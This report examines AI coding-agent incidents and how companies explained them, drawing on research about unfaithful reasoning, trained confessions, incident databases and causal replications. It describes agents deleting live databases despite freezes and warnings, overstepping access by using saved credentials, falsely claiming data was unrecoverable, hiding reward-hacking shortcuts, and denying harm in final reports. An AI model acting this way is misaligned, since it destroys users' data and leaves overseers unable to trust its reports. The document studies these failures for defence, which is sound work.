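A model's chain of thought can omit what influenced its answer, though it seems more trustworthy than a confession because the model writes it before the act, when nobody has accused it of anything. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another test, the researchers trained models in settings where a trick earned a high score without solving the task. The models learned to use the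 trick almost always, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

Explanations can also be wrong when the answer is right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another Anthropic team, Lindsey and colleagues, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Schoolbooks explain addition this way, so a model trained on human text would tend to give the same explanation.

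*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives the best evidence on the other side. In its experiments, one model predicted what another would do in a slightly altered case, first without and then with the second model's explanation of its original choice. Explanations from every main model tested improved the predictions, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong ones. Explanations that had no connection to the model's behaviour would be unlikely to help this much.

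But 20 mistakes would remain, and some explanations were badly misleading. In one question about a car and pedestrians, a model acted against its own explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question. The smallest models' explanations were less reliable, but proprietary models showed no clear trend. Crane stressed that PocketOS had used a flagship model, but that does not make the confession more dependable.

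These tests used short questions with a single decision, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps before it causes harm. Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness, the match between an explanation and the real cause. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing methods do not suit explanations that models write about themselves, so the percentages are rough guides.

Training can strengthen the connection between a model's behaviour and its account of that behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained models to predict how they would behave if the input were different. The models' behaviour changed during training while the example explanations stayed the same, yet their predictions matched the new behaviour more closely than the examples did. The researchers take this as evidence that a model can have some access to its own workings. *Training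 Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) has the more ambitious goal of getting models to describe their internal mechanisms as well as their outputs. Neither result shows that an ordinary coding agent's answer to an upset customer is reliable.

### OpenAI's trained confessions

OpenAI uses "confession" in a narrower sense, for a second output in which a model reports whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write one after its main answer. They graded the confession only on its honesty, and the grade did not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that had cheated on a task was not penalized for reporting it.

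The researchers then tested the model in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing facts, disobeying instructions and cheating on tasks. The model disobeyed its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That number covers all cases, including those with nothing to confess, so it can make the confessions look more complete than they are. For example, if the model had disobeyed in 20% of cases, it would have left 22% of its violations unreported. The model often confessed honestly even before this training, and the training improved its honesty only modestly.

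The agent's confession at PocketOS had none of these features. Crane asked for it in his own words after a disaster, and nobody had a way to grade it. OpenAI's confessions are also narrower in scope, covering whether a model broke an instruction, which a grader can often check, while Crane asked why the agent had broken its instructions. Even an honest report of broken instructions could leave out the token and the backups, because no instruction mentioned them.

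### Using a self-report as a lead

Asking the agent takes almost no effort and can save time. The PocketOS confession contains at least one useful lead, because the agent wrote that it had not checked whether staging and the live system shared a volume. Crane complained in general terms that nothing separated the environments, but the confession gives investigators a specific place to look. Someone can check this within minutes in Railway's records, and it would be worth checking even if the agent's account of its own thinking were entirely made up.

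Investigators can check an agent's account of what it did against logs, and its account of what the rules required against documents. Its statements about why it acted are harder to check and usually call for an experiment.

| Statement in the confession | How to check it |
|---|---|
| It did not read Railway's documentation | Search the session log for requests to those pages |
| Staging and the live system might share a volume | Look up the volume in Railway's records |
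| It broke a rule against destructive commands | Read the rule and see which commands it covers |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Read any reasoning it wrote beforehand, then rerun the task with the volume clearly marked as live |
| It wanted to fix the credential mismatch | Rerun the task without the mismatch |

In the last two rows, investigators change a single fact and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses the same idea to test explanations. In its example, adding the word "secretly" to a story about a worker called Jordan changes a model's judgment of Jordan's motives. A faithful explanation would mention the word. If the model still described Jordan as a generous colleague, its explanation would not reflect what drove its judgment.

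Suppose investigators rerun the PocketOS task 20 times on a copy with made-up data, and the agent deletes the volume in 8 runs. They then mark the volume as live and rerun the task another 20 times. If the agent never deletes the volume, the confession was probably right that a wrong guess about staging played a part, and clearer labels would help. If the agent still deletes it in about 8 runs, the guess was probably not the reason, and labels would be a poor remedy. The agent could have written the same confession in both cases. Anthropic based a claim about one of its own incidents on a model's self-report and later had to retract it.

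Before questioning an agent, investigators should save the log and revoke its credentials. Abdelwahab warns that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and may make things worse while trying to repair it. Each question also becomes part of the text the agent draws on for its next answer, so it is better to put different questions to separate copies of the session. In one copy, investigators could ask why the agent ignored a warning that it never received. If the agent apologizes for ignoring the warning, they should give its other apologies little weight.

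## What deployers wrote about their own incidents

Crane blamed an agent and two vendors for the loss of PocketOS's data. Other deployers have blamed an engineer or themselves. Public statements by the people and companies behind five more incidents in 2025 and 2026 differ in whom they blame, how many control failures they name and what changed afterwards.

### SaaStr's "rogue" agent

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for software companies. In July 2025 he was "vibe coding" an app for it, describing what he wanted and letting an AI agent write the code. Replit provided the agent and hosted the app's data. During a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable.

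Lemkin first described the agent's behavior in moral terms. He complained that it "was lying and being deceptive all day", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. A day later he posted that Replit "goes rogue during a code freeze", in a message that The Stack reproduced.

SaaStr kept the words "lied" and "panicked" in its later write-up, but put them in quotation marks and listed five issues:

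- Replit used one database for both development and live data.
- Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze, and the agent made changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters.
- The agent made false claims about what Replit could restore.
- The agent could not read Replit's internal documentation on backups.
- Users could not discuss plans with the agent without the risk that it would change the code.

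Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident "unacceptable" and promised to separate the two databases automatically. Replit has made that change, the most important one, and now gives each published app its own production database. SaaStr's list of Replit's changes also includes one-click restore, a planning-only mode and agent access to the documentation. Wang, Alam and colleagues later rebuilt the incident and found evidence that the shared database was a cause (*Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 2026).

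SaaStr addressed its own role in the incident in a single line, asking "Our fault?" and answering that it had never imagined the two databases would be the same one. It advised other companies to verify their backups independently but did not mention whether it had kept a copy of its own.

The word "lied" covered two different problems. The missing documentation could explain why the agent was wrong about restoring the data, but not the "fake data, fake reports" that Lemkin had complained about the day before. Moral wording drew attention to the agent's behaviour here, but the changes on SaaStr's list deal with only part of it and leave out the complaint about fake data and reports.

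### "This incident was my fault"

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on working with data. On February 26, 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the club's course platform, along with two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev explained what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. The agent was using Terraform, a program that builds and deletes servers and databases and records what it has built in a state file.

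1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the live platform as if it did not exist and started building everything again.
2. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. While the agent was doing this, he copied the old state file across. The agent unpacked it over the new one, so Terraform's record now covered the live platform.
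4. The agent proposed a single command that deletes everything in the record, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing items one at a time. Grigorev let it run.

AWS, Amazon's cloud service, deleted the automatic backups along with the database. Its support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

Grigorev's announcement on X began "Claude Code wiped our production database with a Terraform command", as the blogger deepakness recorded in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*. In his postmortem, Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault". A researcher would probably have counted the incident as an agent failure after reading only the announcement, but as human error after reading only that sentence of the postmortem.

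Grigorev blamed himself, but he also kept looking for causes. He had let the agent run Terraform commands that he should have reviewed. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had put two projects on the same infrastructure, although the agent had advised against it. Nothing protected the database from deletion, the backups depended on the database, and he had never fully tested restoring a backup. He then took away the agent's permission to run commands, turned on deletion protection and set up independent backups, with a nightly automatic test that restores the data and checks that it is usable.

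Even this postmortem left out details that Grigorev gave later. In an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had been running the agent in a mode that skips requests for permission. He also said he had told it not to touch the live platform and to show him a list before deleting anything.

The interview suggests that corrective actions can lapse, too. Grigorev argued that an agent should have no access to a live database, because a capable one will get around a blocked command. But he accepted that risk for his own small project, and the guardrails he described did not include the ban on agents running commands. He may still follow the ban, but a postmortem records only what its writer had done or intended at the time.

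### "User error" at Amazon

In December 2025 a disruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarized in ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026). The newspaper's sources blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Kiro had reportedly decided to "delete and re-create the environment".

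Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". GeekWire called the reply an unusual public rebuttal. Amazon said that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions) and that the same could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. It said it had since added "numerous safeguards", but named only one, mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

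The reply is useful because it identifies a control failure inside Amazon, but it leaves out what Kiro did. A misconfigured role explains how a deletion was possible, but not why the agent would choose to delete an environment to fix it. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had made that choice.

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. After more coverage in the Financial Times, Amazon published a second correction. It wrote that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said it had since "updated internal guidance".

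Amazon called the cause of this incident "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description. The AI tool contributed to the incident, along with the outdated wiki and the engineer who trusted the advice. Amazon also admitted that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. That admission matters more than the argument about AI, because limiting how far one change can spread would reduce the damage from the next mistake, whoever makes it.

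The incident is also a borderline case, since a person carried out the harmful action. *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalog by Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), separates such cases from those in which the agent acted. Such cases make up 36 of its 487 records.

Corey Quinn, who writes about AWS, was unimpressed by both corrections. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) wrote that Amazon's communications had moved from "informing" to "coping".

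### Meta's short confirmation

That same month, a software engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed its advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours some engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to see. Jyoti Mann of The Information first reported the incident in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, using internal messages and an incident report.

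A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". The word "rogue" came from journalists' headlines and from the AI-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). In *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, Landymore read the spokesperson's comments as an attempt to shift the blame to human error.

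Blaming either culprit does not explain why one employee's change could expose so much data. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's internal report pointed to additional issues behind the breach, but Engadget could not specify them.

### Coding the accounts

Counting what each writer named makes the accounts easier to compare, provided that someone else could repeat the count. These are the rules:

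1. Use the fullest public statement by the organization or person that ran the agent. Leave out leaked documents, later interviews and journalists' conclusions.
2. Record the strongest wording the writer uses for the agent's conduct (mechanical, goal or moral), even if it is in ironic quotation marks. Note separately whom the writer blames.
3. Count each safeguard that the writer describes as missing, wrongly set, bypassed or ignored. Do not count incorrect or missing information, or failures that the reader has to infer.
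4. Assign each failure to the organization the writer holds responsible, even if the writer seems to be wrong.
5. Count a corrective action only if the writer describes a specific change that someone has made or promised. Call it strong if it would work even if nobody took more care than before, and otherwise weak.
6. Write "not stated" if the writer does not discuss control failures or changes at all.

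| Account | Wording and main culprit | Failures in own organization | Failures elsewhere | Strong actions | Weak actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Moral; the agent, then Replit | None named | 3: shared database, no enforceable freeze, no planning-only mode | 2, by Replit: separate databases, one-click restore | 2, by Replit: planning-only mode, access to documentation |
| PocketOS (Crane) | Moral; the agent, then Cursor and Railway | None named | 4: overpowered token, no confirmation, backups in the same volume, failed guardrails | None; asked vendors for 5 changes | None |
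| Amazon, Kiro | Mechanical; the user | 1: misconfigured role | None named | None named | 1: mandatory peer review |
| Amazon, shopping site | Mechanical; the user | 1: no adequate limit on the error's impact | None named | None named | 1: updated guidance |
| Meta | No description of the agent's conduct in its confirmation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| DataTalks.Club (Grigorev) | Goal; himself | 5: unreviewed commands, shared infrastructure, no deletion protection, dependent backups, untested restore | None named | 6: no commands by agents, independent backups, nightly restore test, deletion protection, versioned backups, state file in shared storage | 1: manual review of every plan |

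Several of these coding decisions are debatable. Peer review counts as weak because a reviewer can approve without reading, but another coder might treat a compulsory approval as a barrier. Replit's planning-only mode restrains the agent only when a user remembers to switch it on. Amazon's outdated wiki and Grigorev's misplaced state file helped cause their incidents, but they were faulty information rather than faulty safeguards.

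Kumar and colleagues' registry has stricter rules. Every record needs a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event, and the researchers mark anything the source does not establish as missing. A second coder checked all 487 records but could see the first coder's labels, so the researchers do not report how often two coders would agree. For a table like this one, a second coder should work from the statements alone.

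### Where each search stopped

The two writers who used moral wording named seven control failures, all at vendors, while the others named seven, all in their own organizations. Who owned the systems explains much of this apparent effect of wording. SaaStr and PocketOS were customers of Replit, Cursor and Railway. Amazon had built both Kiro and the cloud Kiro ran on, so it had no vendor to blame.

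Railway and AWS both deleted a customer's backups along with the data, which allows a closer comparison of how the two customers responded to the same control failure. Crane demanded that Railway change this. Grigorev wrote that he had relied too much on backups he had not tested, and within a day he was setting up independent ones. He later complained about AWS, telling Rootly that he didn't know "who decided that was a good idea". Crane's demand was worth making because a vendor's fix protects all its customers, but a deployer can set up its own backups without waiting for anyone.

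In the two moral accounts, Lemkin and Crane blamed the agent but also examined the vendors' controls, where they found real faults. Neither went on to examine their own controls. Deployers may be more tempted to stop investigating at "the vendor failed us" than at "the agent went rogue", because blaming the vendor sounds like a systems explanation and is often correct.

Amazon's first reply shows that an inquiry can also stop at the user, with no anthropomorphic wording at all. Amazon named the misconfigured role, but "not AI" closed the question of whether an agent is more likely than a person to do damage with the same permissions. The expected number of deletions depends on both:

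**expected deletions = tasks × share with excessive permissions × chance of a destructive command**

As a hypothetical example, suppose 500 of a company's tasks have permissions that are too broad. If engineers use a destructive command in 1 of every 1,000 such tasks, the company can expect 0.5 deletions. If agents do so in 1 of every 50, it can expect 10. Amazon is right that the misconfiguration is the same in both cases, but a company that records only the misconfiguration will not learn that its agents need tighter permissions than its engineers.

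Users who blame themselves may also stop looking for other causes. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, and it started deleting her inbox anyway. According to ICAEW, she called the incident a "rookie mistake". Yue also explained that the inbox was so large that the agent had lost her original instruction. That fault in how the agent handles long tasks could affect an experienced user just as easily.

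"My fault" and "user error" both blame a person, yet Grigorev named five control failures and Amazon named one in each reply. This is partly because they wrote different kinds of text. Grigorev wrote a long postmortem for readers who wanted to avoid the same accident. Amazon wrote a few paragraphs to rebut a newspaper while customers were deciding whether to trust Kiro. Grigorev also worked alone, so he had no colleague to protect and no manager to punish him for admitting a mistake. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from who was blamed and how much comes from length, audience and commercial interest.

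Six accounts are also too few to support any general claim, and they are well known because the incidents were dramatic or the companies famous. An agent that deletes a small firm's test data rarely makes the news. A larger sample of public accounts would not remove this selection bias, since Kumar and colleagues caution that they can't tell even from their catalog how many events went undisclosed. They also left how well controls performed out of their statistics, because public sources covered it too poorly.

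News reports are a poor substitute for first-hand accounts. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources they could find and corrected 76 of them, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Two records conflicted with their sources. One, taken from a headline, described an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

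### What companies write for themselves

Companies write public statements with customers, journalists and lawyers in mind. Their internal reviews can be more candid, and leaks from Amazon and Meta show some of the difference.

Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that staff prepared before Amazon's meeting about the March outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure affected a lot at once. It listed new use of generative AI, for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", as a contributing factor. This is a much broader problem than an engineer and an outdated wiki, and it raises the question of whether Amazon should let staff use such tools before safeguards are fully established. Asking that question is closer to Argyris's double-loop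 learning than updating the guidance is.

Internal documents can also be subject to pressure. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that someone deleted the reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from a document for the meeting. The deletion may have been meant to protect Amazon's AI programme, or it may have corrected a mistake, since Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. The note and Amazon's public correction could both be accurate, because the note described a pattern over several months and the correction dealt with a single week.

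Outsiders can't be sure what Amazon changed. Fortune reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote in an email that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon has called reports of new approval requirements false, but Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents additional reviews by senior engineers as Amazon's response. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reported that other internal documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, which would add "controlled friction" to software changes. Amazon's public correction doesn't mention this reset. If these documents are accurate, the table understates how much Amazon did.

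A leaked internal post from Meta bears directly on Amazon's claim that any developer tool could have caused the Kiro outage. The April 2026 post warned that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute", TechSpot reported. Investigators who stop at a misconfigured role would miss that difference between agents and people. Other posts put the rise in major technical and security incidents at 40% over the previous year, but Meta was also changing its software far more often by then, so agents may not have caused the whole increase. Leaks are also not a fair sample of internal reviews, because employees and journalists choose what to make public.

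## Testing whether the reported cause produced the harm

SaaStr blamed a shared database for the loss of its records, and Amazon blamed a misconfigured role for the Kiro outage. Readers usually have to take such explanations on trust. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University published ROGUE-AI, a method for testing them. They treat an incident report as a claim that a particular feature of an agent's surroundings, the hazard, caused the agent to do harm. If the claim is right, agents should cause the harm more often when the hazard is present than when it is absent.

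### Rebuilding an incident

The method has five steps:

1. **Extract the claim.** A model reads the report and writes down the agent's task, its environment, the hazard, the harmful action and the harm. Each element has to match a sentence in the report.
2. **Rebuild the incident offline, with invented data.** The builder may use only facts from the report and its main sources. It fills gaps with neutral defaults, such as a generic system prompt, and may not add any rule, pressure or hint.
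3. **Build a comparison version.** It keeps the task and whatever made the harmful action attractive, and removes only the hazard.
4. **Run agents on both versions several times.** Few reports name the model involved, so the researchers used five recent ones from four developers.
5. **Let code decide whether harm occurred.** A program inspects the files, database rows and sent mail at the end of each run.

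The last step matters because agents often misreport what they did. In 77 of the 136 harmful runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm.

AI agents also did most of the building, at an average cost of $3.28 per replication. A model from a different vendor reviewed each build, and a person stepped in only when the agents could not settle a question.

### The Replit deletion as an experiment

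In the Replit replication, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search page during a code freeze. According to the project's documentation, the test and live systems share a database. The tests recreate the table of executives in that database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the comparison version, the tests use a temporary database, so the agent can run the same tests without wiping the live records.

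Wang and colleagues define the effect of the hazard for a model M as:

**τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]**

Here h is the harm, H is the hazard and ¬H is its absence. The word "do" means that the researchers put the hazard in or took it out themselves, instead of comparing companies that happened to have it with companies that did not. The agents wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs without it, so:

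**τ ≈ 0.5 − 0 = 0.5**

Averaged over five models, sharing the database raised the chance of losing the records by about 50 percentage points, but the models behaved very differently. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records, even in 60 runs of the incident version, so sharing the database had no effect on its results. Two other models, running in the coding products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, asked for permission because of the code freeze. In this reconstruction, the shared database was dangerous with some agents and harmless with others, so SaaStr had good reason to complain about both the database and the agent.

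Another replication, based on a case in Australia, gave a larger effect. In the original case, an OpenAI agent got into official health portals, and the authorities began an inquiry in September 2026. In the replication, agents used a browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs with the hazard and none of 30 runs without it, so τ is about 0.93.

Each model normally ran only three times per version, so chance could easily produce a misleading result. Pooling the five models gives 15 runs per version. If agents caused harm in 4 of 15 runs with the hazard and 0 of 15 without it, chance alone would produce a difference that large slightly less than 5% of the time. With 3 harmful runs instead of 4, the figure is 11%. The researchers also corrected for testing many replications at once, so each result needed stronger evidence to count as significant. Finding no harm in 15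 runs proves little, since the true rate could still be as high as 20%.

### What the 108 replications found

The researchers checked 253 reports and kept the 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm. They then built 108 replications covering 96 of those incidents.

| Model | Harmful runs with the hazard | Harmful runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% |
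| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% |

The rates of 0% or 1% in the right-hand column mostly confirm that the researchers built the comparison versions properly. Those versions are supposed to make the harm impossible, and the researchers checked this by running a script that acted as recklessly as it could. The middle column is the main finding because it shows how often agents ran into the hazard during an ordinary task.

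Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications. This total combines quite different results.

| Result | Replications |
|---|---|
| The five models caused harm, and the difference passed the statistical test | 32 |
| The five models caused harm, but the difference did not pass | 23 |
| The five models caused harm, but there was no completed comparison | 2 |
| Only older or weaker models caused harm | 23 |
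| A model caused harm in later rounds, mostly after the researchers allowed more steps or added a missing detail about the product | 16 |
| No model caused harm | 12 |

The first five rows make up the 89%. The five recent models account for only 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%, and the statistical evidence is solid for 30%. The higher figure is a fair measure of whether the reported event could happen with some model, but the lower ones are more useful to a company deciding what to fix today. For example, a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a digital wallet recurred only with an older model.

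### Ordinary hazards

Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused harm in real use. The rest were mostly demonstrations by security researchers or tests by developers. In 62 of the 72, nobody was attacking the agent. It was doing its task when it came across something ordinary, such as a path to a live system, an overlong inbox or an amount in the wrong unit.

This is the study's most important result for deployers, because they could have found many of these hazards before the agent did. Fernhill could have searched its files for live keys in a few minutes. But hazards are easier to find in hindsight, and some of these were well hidden. In one incident, a user's documents were stored in iCloud and only empty placeholders remained on the computer. An agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. Both commercial coding products repeated this in every run, and according to the study, such a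 hazard can pass the user's own check. In the Replit case, the customer hadn't set up the shared database and didn't expect it.

The environment mattered far more than the choice of model. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. These percentages depend on what the researchers compared: 108 very different situations and just five models. In 39 replications, some models caused harm and others did not, so a different model might have prevented those incidents. The formula can't show this because it removes the hazard and keeps the model. Testing the model's contribution requires changing the model while keeping the hazard.

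Wang and colleagues also looked for causes of harm within individual runs. They cut 208 harmful runs at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, with one thing changed each time. In 118 runs, at least one change removed most of the harm. Usually the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw the hazard and went ahead in 22 of its 49 harmful runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of 49. A postmortem that covered only the shared database would miss that behaviour, and the company might keep using an agent that ignores warnings.

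### Which remedies worked

The researchers tested several small changes on the replications that each model failed most often.

| Change | Harmful runs, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A note of the same length that does not mention the hazard | 83–98% |
| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
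| A note stating the hazard | 58–82% |
| The safe method named in the task | 17–60% |
| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |

Repeating a rule helped very little, which fits SaaStr's experience with eleven warnings in capital letters. The best results came from adding a note after every tool output that the tests would delete the live database. With that note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 runs, but another model still did so in 62% of runs.

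Such a warning remains a weak corrective action, because it depends on the model following it. Someone also has to know about the hazard to write the warning. An engineer who knows that the tests delete live data would do better to give the tests their own database, as the comparison version does.

The researchers also tried defences that came from the incident reports or from vendors' fixes. They then changed the form of some harmful actions to get past a defence, for example by moving data to a location that a blocklist did not cover. Adding up their results for all five models gives these totals:

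| Defence | Harmful runs | Harmful runs after the change of form |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks in the tools, such as narrower credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Confirmation looks perfect here with a simulated user that approved only what the task had asked for, but real users get tired and start clicking "allow", as Fisher and Galluzzo warned. Confirmation can also interfere with the work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation and 94 of 234 (40%) with no defence, although the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation.

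### What a replication leaves open

A replication tests one hazard at a time, but most incidents have several causes. Suppose Fernhill's agent deletes the live bookings in 8 of 20 runs. Moving the key out of the configuration file would prevent all 8 deletions, and so would making the live database refuse commands from the test server. Either change alone lowers the deletion rate by 0.4, and making both lowers it no further. A researcher who tested only the key would correctly identify it as a cause but learn nothing about the database. The test would also miss the nine-day-old backup, which affected how much Fernhill lost but not whether the agent deleted anything.

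The researchers had no access to company logs, so they had to guess what the reports left out. They could not reproduce the Kiro and Terraform deletions in their cloud versions of the incidents, and they think this is because the reports describe the destructive command but little of what led up to it. Amazon's explanation therefore remains untested, partly because Amazon published so little about what Kiro was doing. The failed reproductions don't show that the reports were false.

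Results for single incidents are also less reliable than the totals. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the overall rates of harm were similar, at 11 of 30 runs and 11 of 33. But for 5 of the 11 incidents, the two versions disagreed on whether the incident repeated.

### A deletion wrongly blamed on an agent

Some reports turn out to be wrong before anyone tries to replicate them. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records, could not confirm 7, and found that 2 conflicted with their sources.

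One of those two concerned the deleted Swedish television season, from the reality show *The Challenge*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, October 14, 2026) summarized a report from the newspaper Aftonbladet. According to Aftonbladet's unnamed sources, the production company had given an AI agent access to the server that held the finished season, and the agent had deleted the whole season. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but did not know of any AI involvement.

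The next day Tom's Hardware published *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, although the article itself reported that TV4 had investigated and blamed "the human factor". TechRadar's page title began "Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show". A researcher who relied on headlines would have counted this as an agent incident. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported TV4's finding that a person had deleted the show and that no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to re-edit the season, and the premiere moved to 2027.

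TV4 had commissioned the show, so it was not a neutral party. Its denial is better evidence than an anonymous tip, but it isn't proof. "Human error" also explains very little. Whoever or whatever deleted the season had permission to do so, and TV4's programme director said a backup had failed. Those problems need fixing whether a person or an AI agent deleted the season.

### How databases classify causes

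Anyone who classifies incidents must choose which cause to record, and researchers who later count the records can find only the causes that were recorded. When a report gave several causes, Wang and colleagues kept the one closest to the agent's decision. They therefore filed the deletion at DataTalks.Club under "wrong target", although Grigorev had named five failed controls. They used "unchecked authority", their category for missing confirmations and limits, only when no other category fit. It covers 21 of the 72 incidents with real harm, but such a control was probably missing in many more. They also left out incidents caused by a vendor's own infrastructure.

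The Agent Incident Registry, by Kumar and colleagues, is larger and records more about each event. It has 487 records, drawn from 602 candidates after the researchers merged duplicates. Nobody attacked the agent in 92 of the records, and 87 of those involved real harm, which supports the finding that ordinary use causes a lot of damage. Separate fields cover the type of system, how independently it acted, what triggered the event, whether a person or the agent took the harmful step, which safeguards existed and what changed afterwards.

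In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't show how the safeguards performed, and the agent's level of tool access is unknown in every record, so the registry can't show how often safeguards fail. Its published scheme also has no field for the decisions behind a failure, such as who approved the agent's access or why nobody acted on an earlier warning. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

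The registry uses labels from the security organization OWASP, including "Rogue Agents", which covers agents that act harmfully or deceptively outside their intended role, even if an attacker controls them. A record can have several labels, so an event labeled "Rogue Agents" may also be labeled as tool misuse or privilege abuse. Wang and colleagues gave the name ROGUE-AI to a method that looks for causes in the agent's surroundings, so the word "rogue" evidently did not keep them from looking there.

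*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, grades each incident for overreach and deception, in four tiers based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. METR's *June 2026 progress report* defines overreach as how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond what the user intended. Grading the agent's conduct captures behaviour that a list of misconfigurations would miss, but it is hard to establish what an agent knew.

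The same event at Fernhill would look different in each scheme:

| Scheme | Probable entry for Fernhill | What the entry would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' cause labels | Wrong target | The missing approval, the unread alert and the old backup |
| Kumar and colleagues | Agent acted, no attacker, real harm, plus any safeguards that Fernhill described | Who left the key in the file, and why Fernhill allowed it |
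| METR | Some overreach, for using a key it found; no deception | Most of Fernhill's own failures |

According to Kumar and colleagues' comparison of incident databases, the OECD's monitor focuses on harm, severity, the people affected and location, while the AI Incident Database has optional classifications that include causes. AIAAIC, another public collection, records some information about governance.

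A database could easily add a field for organizational causes, but the field would stay blank until companies published that information, as the registry's empty column for tool access shows.

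## OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. By the end of August, Hugging Face, OpenAI and two outside research organizations had published accounts of the intrusion. OpenAI combined vivid language about the agents with a long list of its own control failures. We would not expect this if vivid language simply led organizations to overlook their failures, because the most vivid accounts would then list the fewest.

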